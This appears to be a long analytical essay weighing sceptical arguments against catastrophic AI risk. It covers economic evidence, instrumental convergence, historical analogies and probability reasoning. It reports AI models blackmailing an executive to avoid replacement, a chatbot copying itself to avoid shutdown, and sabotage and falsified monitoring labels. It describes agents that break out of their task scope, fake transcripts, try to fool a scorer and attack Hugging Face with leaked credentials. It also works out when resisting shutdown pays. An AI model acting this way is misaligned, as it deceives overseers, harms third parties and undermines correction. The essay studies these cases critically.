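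The 0.3% measures what building the data centres adds to the economy and leaves out anything the finished machines do, so it would be about the same if the data centres stood idle. Furman thinks that AI is also starting to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". That remark is better evidence for the sceptics than the 0.3%, though it is a judgement and not a result of the model.

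Small effects can also mean that people aren't yet using a technology properly. Carollo and colleagues found that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, recalls that the economist Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that the internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine. The comparison is imperfect, because a productivity boom driven by information technology was already under way when Krugman wrote, and the Federal Reserve paper finds no such boom from AI. Slow adoption may also give people time to react, but a system that escaped its owners' control would not have to wait for cautious firms to adopt it.

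Physical work is a further obstacle. Richards and colleagues argue that AI needs people to mine metals, run power stations, make chips and lay cables, and that a superintelligent AI would presumably realise this and keep people alive. Robotics also advances more slowly than software, since nobody can copy a robot instantly. Bengio replies that AI with the skills of a robotics researcher could speed robotics up. He also thinks AI could become dangerous without matching every human ability. Matching the best AI researchers would be enough, because a company could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, which might produce much more capable systems within months.

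Pinker's point about experiments applies here. Mathematics needs no laboratory, and a computer can check the answer, so one would expect AI to advance there first. The Riemann proof is therefore weaker evidence about drug discovery or robotics, where someone has to build something and test it. AI research falls in between. Its experiments run on computers, but they are expensive, and a hundred thousand artificial researchers would have to share the same chips.

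Both sides now agree about most of the test results, but they disagree about whether skill at cognitive tasks turns into the ability to gain and hold power. Good scores on more exams won't settle that, though other observations could. One would be an AI agent that started with a little money and, without human help, earned enough to pay for its own computing month after month. Another would be AI-run companies that regularly drove human-run competitors out of business. A third would be progress in AI research that sped up more than growth in chips and staff could explain.

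Holding power is harder than gaining it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that AI can break into other people's systems, but breaking into a system isn't enough to keep control of it. Stronger evidence that AI could hold power would be a system that kept its money and computers while competent people tried to take them away. There is little sign of this yet, and the evaluation group METR judged in October 2026 that the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because their capabilities were limited.

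Richards and colleagues propose a much more demanding sign, a fully automated supply chain from the mine to the data centre. That is a reasonable condition for an AI that aims to survive without humans, but it is too strict for one that aims only to be in charge, because rulers have always depended on other people to grow their food and make their weapons. An AI that could pay, persuade or threaten enough people wouldn't need to automate the supply chain.

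Future evidence could also favour the sceptics. Suppose AI keeps outscoring experts on every test for several more years, but agents given money and freedom to act keep losing the money and having that freedom withdrawn. That would be good evidence that power depends on things the tests don't measure, such as trust, reputation and control of physical assets, and it should lower estimates of the risk of an AI takeover.

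## The argument that machines have no wants and only people are dangerous

Some sceptics accept that people may build superhuman AI, but not that it would turn on them of its own accord. They argue that a machine has no hunger, fear or ambition, so it has no reason to seize anything, and that if AI does terrible harm, people will be behind it. This argument disputes step 2 of the basic case, in which some AI either acts toward ends people did not intend or serves people who mean harm. Even if the argument is completely right, it rules out only the first of these possibilities.

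### Where the drive to dominate comes from

Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a well-known version of the argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They think people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our own history. Among our primate ancestors, a clever animal could rise in the group and leave more offspring. But intelligence only helps achieve goals and doesn't supply them. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, yet they live mostly alone and the females don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. Zador and LeCun suggest that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They also argue that AI never needed a survival instinct because it didn't go through natural selection.

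LeCun still had "zero concerns" about human extinction in October 2026, after a summer of incidents with AI agents, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

Steven Pinker made a similar argument in 2015, which Torres (2017) quotes in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*. He wrote that frightening forecasts about AI "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence", and found it telling that so few forecasters imagine AI developing along female lines, able to solve problems but with no wish to rule. The philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes a later version of the remark with approval in *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, published by Human Progress. Boudry adds in a footnote that women also have an instinct for self-preservation and won't let anyone tamper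 with their goals.

Written out, the argument looks like this:

1. In animals, natural selection produced the drive to dominate.
2. Natural selection did not produce AI.
3. So AI will have no drive to dominate unless somebody puts it there.
4. AI could take control from people only if it had such a drive.
5. So AI will not take control unless somebody makes it want to.

Premise 1 is plausible, but 3 doesn't follow from 1 and 2, because showing that one process produces a trait doesn't show that nothing else can. Bats evolved sonar, for example, but engineers also built it for submarines.

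Premise 2 was also easier to accept in 2019 than it is now. Language models learn from text that people wrote, much of it about lying, rivalry and revenge, so they can imitate those habits without having evolved them. Developers also do select among AI systems. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that competition between companies already amounts to natural selection and will favour selfish systems. In their paper *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich reply that the process is more like domestication, because people decide which systems to keep and can choose docile ones. They do agree that AIs that reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry argues that such AIs are still some way off.

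Domestication is a reasonable comparison, but it is less reassuring than it sounds because breeders also get traits they didn't select for. People who bred dogs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe. Similarly, a company that keeps whichever AI does best on its tests may get an obedient system, or one that is only good at passing them.

### Goals without desires

Premise 4 is the weakest part of the argument. Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, had quoted a science writer's claim that an AI without feelings could not want to do anything. Torres replied that a bulldozer has no feelings but can still wreck a city if someone wedges the throttle forward. Builders also destroy ant colonies to make way for houses without hating ants.

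The basic case for catastrophic AI risk needs only a system that chooses actions because they lead to some result, and that tries something else when an obstacle gets in the way. It doesn't depend on whether the system experiences anything like wanting. The objection about projecting human motives is therefore a fair criticism of films in which computers plead for their lives, but it doesn't refute the basic case. The bulldozer comparison is also weak, since a bulldozer can't plan around the person who comes to turn it off. People who worry about AI still have to show that unintended goals arise, and that a system would pursue them against resistance.

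Bengio describes how a machine could come to behave dangerously. Engineers decide how a system learns but not what it does, and they can't list everything that would be unacceptable, so they give it a goal and an approximate set of safety rules. If the system can easily reach the goal within the rules, it behaves as intended. If it can't, a capable system will tend to interpret the rules in ways that fit their wording but defeat their purpose, as lawyers might for a client. If this account is right, systems should behave worst when they can't complete a task honestly.

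### How much instrumental convergence proves

The usual reason for expecting resistance is instrumental convergence, the thesis that a few intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, help with almost any final goal. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), a journalist asked Geoffrey Hinton whether Anthropic's model Claude has a survival instinct. Hinton replied that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will work out that it has to survive to do its job.

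Melanie Mitchell answered that a person asked to get a cup of coffee doesn't start by gathering all the world's resources and making sure nobody can stop them. Boudry points out that a chess program doesn't resist being switched off when it is one move from checkmate. He thinks designers should make every goal conditional and limited in time, and add a rule that any resistance to shutdown sets the system's reward to zero. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argues that a system can care about surviving only if its existence is precarious, like that of a living cell, so survival can't be a mere subgoal.

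Di Paolo's claim is about caring, but a system can act to keep itself running without caring, just as a laptop dims its screen when the battery is low. Mitchell's and Boudry's objections are more serious because they are about behaviour.

The argument that machines have no wants is less reassuring the longer a task takes. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that someone interrupts a system. Over a 60-day task, the chance of at least one interruption is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. A system working toward a distant result could therefore gain a lot by preventing interruptions, while one whose goal is only to choose the next chess move would gain nothing.

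Boudry's rule about rewards would help only if breaches came to light. Let *V* be the value of finishing the task, *p* the chance that people interrupt it, and *d* the chance that they catch the system resisting and cut its reward to zero. Suppose, for simplicity, that resistance always prevents the interruption. Then

expected reward from complying = (1 − *p*) × *V*

expected reward from resisting = (1 − *d*) × *V*

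and resisting pays whenever *d* is smaller than *p*. With a 45% chance of interruption and a 20% chance of getting caught, the rule fails. It also gives the system a reason to hide what it does.

This calculation assumes a system that always picks the action with the highest expected reward. Grace objects that no such system can exist because it would need an impossible amount of computation. Real systems fall on a range, which might run from an ordinary thermostat, to one that also controls the windows, to one that builds a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees. Grace doubts that businesses would want systems at the far end, since employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways.

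*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* objects that the standard defences of the thesis don't show that AI would go as far as disempowering humanity. Defenders can reply that step 2 doesn't need so strong a claim, because an agent that takes a little more access than it should, whenever that helps, is already acting toward ends people did not intend. This reply saves step 2, but it doesn't show that an agent that oversteps would go on to take over the world. The objection is a sound reason to lower the estimated probability of takeover, though it doesn't rule takeover out.

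### Blackmail and sabotage in tests

Researchers have tested how far current models will go. In Anthropic's best-known experiment, from 2025, a model manages a fictional company's email. It learns that an executive plans to wipe it at five o'clock and replace it, and that he is having an affair. In a run that Boudry quotes, Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the wipe. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* gives the highest rate of blackmail as 96%, for Claude Opus 4.

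*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer account of the same research, reports that models from across the industry sometimes behaved this badly. Two related tests give a model the chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved about 22% of the time across all three tests. Anthropic has since listed case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels meant for monitoring other AI systems.

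Critics object that the scenarios are contrived. Boudry calls the blackmail scenario ham-fisted, with every detail pointing to the same ending and sympathetic colleagues mourning the AI as if it were about to be executed. Quanta Magazine makes a similar complaint about an experiment by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception. Hinton described the experiment in a July 2025 lecture, saying that a chatbot had copied itself to another server because it didn't want to be shut down. But the researchers had told the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs and that "Nothing else matters", and had given it an email that explained how it might copy itself.

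The criticism is partly right. A member of Anthropic's alignment team said the point of the blackmail exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers" (quoted in Willison 2026). The 96% blackmail rate comes from a scene written to tempt the model, so it is almost no evidence of how often the model would blackmail anyone in an ordinary office. Hinton's conclusion that the chatbot wanted to survive also goes beyond the evidence, because the instructions alone could explain what it did.

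Still, a contrived test can be informative, as car crash tests are. The AI tests show that training didn't reliably stop a model from harming someone when its instructions and the situation pushed it that way. In a discussion in Human Progress's newsletter, one participant said that models which resist shutdown under one wording comply under another, which looks more like role-play than a stable drive. Another agreed that today's models have no such drive, but said they don't need one. Boudry himself says that role-play can work just like deception, and that this is reason enough not to give today's agents free access to your email and bank account. Mitchell warns that an agent with such access could have catastrophic effects even if it were only playing a role.

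### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The authors estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible because the program can't be broken into that way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox, a sealed environment meant to keep it apart from the others.

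METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened next. The agents' sandboxes shared a store of software packages. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task noticed that it could create folders there and that other agents could read the folders' names, so it asked for help in a folder name. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

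*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that within four hours the agents had a cheat that let them calculate the flag for any task in the test. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. ("Believed" here refers to the reasoning that the agents wrote out, not to any inner experience.) They spent days trying to fool this check, but OpenAI had not set it up, so they could have received full marks by submitting the flags.

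One agent with a large computing budget handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, while others worked on falsifying transcripts or tampering with the scoring. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained faked records of commands, all of which appeared to be small trials. Agents that were running out of budget volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own runs. One went ahead after another agent told it to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath".

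This work led agents to attack Hugging Face in search of records that might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next morning it found a way to upload a dataset that made the company's server return unrelated files. That afternoon another agent ran its own code on Hugging Face's machines. About 700 agents took part in the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 that had already been using the message board for several hours. They got into private databases and code. Many stopped suddenly early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

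Early reports, such as Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, said the agents had wanted to steal the test's answers. METR looked at the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that most had several reasons for joining.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
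| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60% of them, the main motive was to understand the scorer, and for about 30% it was to find solutions or records. The early reports therefore had some basis but were incomplete.

The agents identified the attack as outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged this but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it considered this social engineering. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

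These findings have limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove confidential details from their report. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. The figures in the table come from this automated reading, and METR did not have time to check them closely. The evidence for the attack's scale and main stages is stronger because the agents' messages record them.

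### What the break-in is evidence for

In *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, Constantin (2026) reports that LeCun blames leaky sandboxes for the rogue agents. He is right that better isolation would have prevented this attack. But poor isolation explains only how the agents could attack Hugging Face, not why they tried. OpenAI had not asked anyone to attack it, and the agents' instructions restricted each of them to one flaw in one program.

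The agents also behaved much as Bengio had described two years earlier. They had a goal and a rule, many could not satisfy both, and they looked for a way to look as if they had kept the rule. Nobody had staged the situation to tempt them, but it did favour misbehaviour, because the task was hacking and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such dangerous requests. One OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had received some training in working together. Ordinary office assistants work under different conditions, so similar attacks by them are less likely, but companies do train and test AI for hacking.

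This also partly supports Boudry and LeCun. The agents volunteered for permadeath, which an agent with a survival instinct would not do, and METR found no sign that they wanted to rule anyone. They energetically pursued access and resources, two of the intermediate goals that instrumental convergence predicts, but often gave up a third, their own survival, because the information would help other agents cheat. Lacking a survival instinct did not make them less willing to break into a company's computers.

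The break-in is much weaker evidence about takeover. By 13 July the agents had found no general way past the scorer they imagined, and they lost their access to Hugging Face once the company acted. METR did not examine whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gave her personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, where she called the attack "a major warning shot". That seems a fair description of step 2. Steps 3 and 4 require an AI that people can't stop, but people stopped these agents within days.

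### Stories about bad AI

Another explanation for bad behaviour is that language models learned it from the novels, films and essays about dangerous AI in their training data, where machines often scheme to avoid being switched off. If so, a sceptic might say, pessimists are afraid of behaviour that their own stories taught the models.

Kutasov and colleagues tested this idea on Claude. They considered three explanations for the blackmail: training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, the behaviour had spread from training in other skills, or safety training had left a gap. They concluded that the gap was mainly responsible. Nearly all of Claude's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, so when the model was placed in a dramatic scene as an agent, it drew on what it had learned from its original training text. They therefore largely agree with the critics who call the blackmail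 role-play.

Two results support this. In the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scene had a name other than Claude, as if it were playing a different character. Models also misbehaved less after the researchers trained them on invented stories in which an AI behaves well, even though the stories weren't about blackmail or anything else resembling the tests. Training on a larger set that also included documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

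This doesn't prove that science fiction caused the problem, because good stories might help whatever the source of the bad behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues say only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from fiction. A more direct test would remove the stories about bad AI from the training text and leave everything else alone. Fiction also seems a poor explanation for the Hugging Face attack, since the reasoning METR quotes is about scorers, budgets and credentials, not about rebelling against humans.

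Even if a model sends a blackmail threat because AIs do that in stories, the victim still receives it. But this explanation would give grounds for optimism, because developers can change what a model is trained on. According to Anthropic, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test.

That success is narrower than it looks. When the researchers trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its values reduced it to about 3%. Training the model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas reduced misbehaviour as much with far less text, and the improvement carried over better to other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included scenarios like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than later models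 in situations unlike its training. A developer could therefore train a model not to blackmail people and still leave much of the underlying problem in place.

### People as the only danger

Many sceptics who doubt that AI will act by itself say the real danger is people. Zador and LeCun end their essay by imagining a world war fought by robots under human command, for which "we will have only ourselves to blame". Carl Franzen, a technology journalist, worries less about AI killing everyone than about some humans using it to oppress and kill others (Franzen 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*). This is a reasonable view of which danger is greater. But the basic case includes people who mean harm, so someone who holds this view has accepted one form of step 2.

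The view needs a further argument to count as a dismissal of catastrophic AI risk. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct one from remarks in the press and call it the Argument from Human Frailty. They use "frailty" to mean all the ordinary limits of people and organisations, including ignorance, carelessness, selfishness and bad regulation.

1. AI can pose an existential risk only if human frailty plays a part.
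2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. So people can reduce the risk in this way.
4. People have good reasons to reduce those frailties anyway.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend much on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.

The conclusion, that there is little need to spend much on those scenarios, follows from the premises, so the argument is valid. Premise 4 is hard to dispute. Premise 5 is much more doubtful, because having one good way to reduce a risk is not a reason to neglect the others. For example, car makers test brakes even though driving sober also prevents crashes.

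Swoboda and colleagues also question premise 1. Several research groups might each do something sensible, and the danger might appear only when someone combines their results. AI systems might also do part of the research themselves. A defender can answer that combining results carelessly and leaving research to unsupervised machines are both frailties. But if every such case counts, premise 1 is true of any harm that any technology could do, since somebody always built, sold or failed to forbid the technology. The argument then supports only the uncontroversial conclusion that people should avoid mistakes that lead to disaster, and it gives no guidance about which mistakes those are.

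One can describe the break-in at Hugging Face entirely as human error. The test contained impossible tasks, the sandboxes shared a package store, and OpenAI restarted the experiments on 7 July although other agents had already used that store to communicate in June. But correcting these mistakes requires knowing that agents given impossible tasks will look for ways to cheat and will recruit one another. That knowledge comes from studying how AI behaves when it pursues goals nobody intended, research that proponents of the argument consider unnecessary.

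Some human failings may also be impossible to correct. Swoboda and colleagues note that Hinton and LeCun, both leading experts, disagree so widely about the danger that at least one of them must be fundamentally wrong. If experts can be that wrong, a plan that depends on people becoming wise enough in time is not very safe. Swoboda and colleagues still grant that many serious risks from AI would shrink if people corrected familiar failings, and they consider this a useful argument for regulation.

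Bengio treats human conduct and the control of AI as separate problems, either of which can cause a catastrophe. If everyone cooperated perfectly, people could avoid building any system they might not be able to control, and learning to control one would not be urgent. But companies and governments are racing each other. If researchers found a way to make AI reliably obedient, it would obey whoever owned it, including a government that wanted to crush its opponents. A sceptic who puts the chance of a rogue AI at zero and the chance of catastrophic misuse at 3% still estimates a 3% chance of catastrophe.

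## The argument that earlier technologies were managed

Many people who accept that AI could do great harm, on its own or through misuse, still expect society to cope because it coped with dynamite, cars and nuclear power. They dispute step 3 of the basic case, that nobody stops the danger in time, and sometimes step 4, that the result is a catastrophe.

This expectation can rest on either of two arguments. The first is that people who predicted doom have always been wrong, so those who predict it today probably are too. The second is that some inventions really were dangerous, and people brought them under control. The two are hard to reconcile, because anyone who warned of a real danger was right, even if people later controlled it.

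### Prophecies that failed

Many predicted disasters have not happened. Paul Ehrlich expected famines in the 1970s that did not come. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give another example in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, arguing that encryption would help criminals hide from the police. Court rulings and later executive decisions undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. There have been false alarms about AI too. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse, then released it that November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

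A long list of false alarms justifies giving little weight to a warning that nobody has examined. If, for illustration, one in 50 past warnings of disaster was right, a new warning has about a 2% chance of being right until someone examines the reasons behind it. But a 2% chance of disaster is far too high to dismiss, and examining the reasons could raise or lower that estimate.

It can also be hard to tell which alarms were false. Companies and governments spent some $300 billion or more before 2000 to stop computers from misreading the date, and little went wrong on 1 January. Some people conclude that the repairs worked. Others point out that countries that did much less, such as Italy, also had few failures. The title of Lind's *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (2026) compares the fear of AI to the fear of Covid. People still argue about whether governments overreacted to Covid,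 but it is an odd example of a false alarm, because the World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021.

On their book's website, If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that the rule "nothing ever happens" works very well most of the time, but object that it fails when it matters most. Scott Alexander's essay *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* describes a security guard who assumes every strange noise is the wind. If burglars come on one night in a thousand, the guard is right 99.9% of the time and no use to anyone. This is a reason for him to go and look when that takes little effort, not to call the police whenever he hears something.

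### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most careful case that people will manage AI as they managed earlier inventions, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to include even transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change society over decades, as those did, and think people can keep control of it without drastic measures. In slides of the same title on the World Bank's website, Narayanan writes of our preparedness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track."

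Their reasoning starts from the claim that adoption is slow. Someone has to turn a new capability into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to rearrange their work around it. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until their owners redesigned them around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes could cause serious harm. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers couldn't safely let them learn by trial and error on the road.

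Slow adoption gives safety rules time to catch up. Steamboat, mining, meatpacking and aviation companies all competed at first by neglecting safety, until regulation ended the practice. After the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new limits such as automatic halts. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to apply similar caution to AI, trying a system on small jobs before trusting it with large ones. A system that took its orders absurdly literally would fail the small jobs and not be given the large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media turned out worse, because its harms are hard to trace and regulators were slow.

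For the dangers that remain, they recommend building the capacity to absorb harm and recover (resilience) rather than trying to keep powerful AI in few hands (nonproliferation). A policy that depends on keeping a model secret fails completely once somebody steals or reproduces the model. When someone requests a persuasive email, a model can't distinguish marketing from fraud, so they would rely on email filters and secure browsers. Against biological weapons, they would screen orders for synthetic genetic material and track dangerous supplies. The same defences would work against an AI acting on its own.

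This is a sound objection to the basic case, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't use it to dismiss the risk. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI acts against its developers' intentions, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements settled the question, and Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want governments to fund research on AI risks and collect reports of accidents.

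Their case has two gaps that matter for catastrophes. They leave out military AI, saying it needs a separate analysis. They also assume that AI is similar enough to past technologies to follow the same patterns, yet they write that there is "no useful reference class" when they criticise numerical estimates of AI risk. They could reasonably answer that historians know far more about how inventions spread than about how often inventions cause catastrophes. But then the historical record would support their forecast of slow adoption and be of little use in judging the chance of disaster.

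### Agreement with the authors of AI 2027

In November 2025 Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, the scenario in which an AI may kill nearly everyone by 2030. The essay defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work with others at least as well as the best humans. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that if people developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade, things would not be normal at all and the normal-technology view would have failed.

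So their main disagreement is about step 1. The three *AI 2027* authors' median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor think it can't be developed in a laboratory, because a system would need slow feedback from the real world to become that capable. Their reassurance assumes that superhuman AI is a long way off, so it is a mistake to cite their work as evidence that people will manage such AI.

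*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) acknowledges that its view is more likely to be "wrong wholesale than slightly wrong". In the joint essay, both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but within a year of the essay AI was proving new mathematical results with little human help. Even the group with the shorter timelines had underestimated the pace of progress in mathematics. This doesn't refute the argument about feedback from the real world, because mathematics hardly needs such feedback.

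### What a perfect record would prove

Suppose that every dangerous technology so far had turned out well. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the 18th century how much such a record should reassure anyone. Let *p* be the unknown chance that a dangerous technology ends in catastrophe, and treat every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. The chance of *n* technologies in a row without a catastrophe is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a long run of successes makes high values of *p* implausible. The chance that the next technology fails is the average of the values that remain, weighted by how plausible they are:

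∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. This is the rule of succession. The last column below shows the result for a different starting belief, known as the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to values of *p* near 0 and near 1.

| Technologies so far, with no catastrophe | Chance that the next one fails, by Laplace's rule | The same, with the Jeffreys prior |
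| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 20% | 12.5% |
| 20 | 4.5% | 2.4% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 998 | 0.1% | 0.05% |

Even a perfect record of managing 100 technologies leaves about a 1% chance that the next one causes a catastrophe, which is much too high to ignore when everyone could die. To get that chance down to 0.1%, people would need to have safely managed nearly a thousand equally dangerous inventions.

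The rule makes the strong assumption that every technology has the same unknown chance of disaster. It also starts pessimistically, giving a 50% chance of catastrophe when there is no record at all. A sceptic may reasonably start lower. Someone who begins as if they had already seen a thousand safe technologies will end up at about 0.1%, but nearly all of that confidence comes from the starting belief rather than from history.

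The choice of what to count makes an even bigger difference. The zip and the bicycle could never have killed everyone, so their safety is no evidence about technologies that could. If only nuclear weapons, engineered germs and perhaps one other invention belong on the list, the rule gives 20%. That figure isn't good evidence for worrying about AI either, because with only three cases it mostly reflects the rule's starting assumption.

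Counting nuclear weapons as one success also treats them as finished business. By 2026, 81 years had passed since anyone last used one in war. If each year is a separate trial, the rule gives a 1/83, or 1.2%, chance of use in the next year. The chance of getting through the next *m* years without one is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), so over 50 years the chance of at least one use is 1 − 82/132, or 38%. (Using a nuclear weapon need not lead to a wider catastrophe.)

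Laplace illustrated his rule of succession with the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. He added that anyone who understood why it rises should be far more confident than the rule suggests. Knowledge of how a thing works should outweigh a count of past cases, and for AI that knowledge could raise or lower the estimated risk.

### A record that someone is alive to read

No technology has wiped out humanity, but we would observe this however dangerous past technologies had been, because if one had killed everybody, nobody would be left to observe it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this problem in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), arguing that survivors will tend to underestimate how often observer-killing disasters happen because these disasters leave no one where they occur to count them.

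Suppose there is a 50% chance that technologies are safe, with no risk of causing extinction, and a 50% chance that they are dangerous, with each carrying a 5% risk. If they are dangerous, the chance of surviving 20 of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. By ordinary reasoning, surviving all 20 is evidence of safety, and it lowers the chance that technologies are dangerous from 50% to 26%. On a strong reading of the shadow argument, the chance should stay at 50%, because observers were bound to find that they had survived.

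In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas denies that the historical record misleads us in this way. An older story about a firing squad, by the philosopher John Leslie, helps to explain why. Fifty expert marksmen fire at a prisoner, and they all miss. He could not have observed any other result, but he should still suspect that they missed on purpose. His survival is evidence of this because he was much more likely to survive if they meant to spare him.

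The critics seem to have the better argument, so sceptics may count humanity's survival as evidence for their view. But in the example, doing so only lowers the chance that the next technology causes extinction from 2.5% to 1.3%, which is still too high to dismiss.

The problem also affects only extinction. If a technology had killed a billion people or permanently enslaved humanity, survivors would remember it, so the absence of such events is real evidence. Survivors would also remember accidents and narrow escapes, so the record of those is evidence too.

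### How good the record is

The nuclear record includes several narrow escapes. On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A single low-voltage switch kept one of them from exploding. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By several accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, talked him out of it. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report a false alarm; sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered it.

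People warned of the danger of nuclear weapons early, and governments did not listen. In June 1945 a committee of scientists led by James Franck, with Leo Szilard among its members, warned that a surprise nuclear attack on Japan would set off an arms race. Two months later the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, killing between 110,000 and 210,000 people, and by 1986 the world had about 70,000 warheads. The first serious controls, a hotline between Washington and Moscow and a partial ban on tests, came in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides.

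Leaded petrol did its harm more slowly, and governments took even longer to act. Petrol with a lead compound that made engines run smoothly went on sale in 1923. In October 1924 five workers who made the compound at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning. The next year public health scientists warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison people in cities, but a government committee found no grounds for a ban. The United States banned leaded petrol for cars in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimated in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* that lead from petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or 2.6 per person.

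The optimists' best example is the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy it. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Countries have since phased out nearly 99% of the gases it covers, and UN scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover by about 2066.

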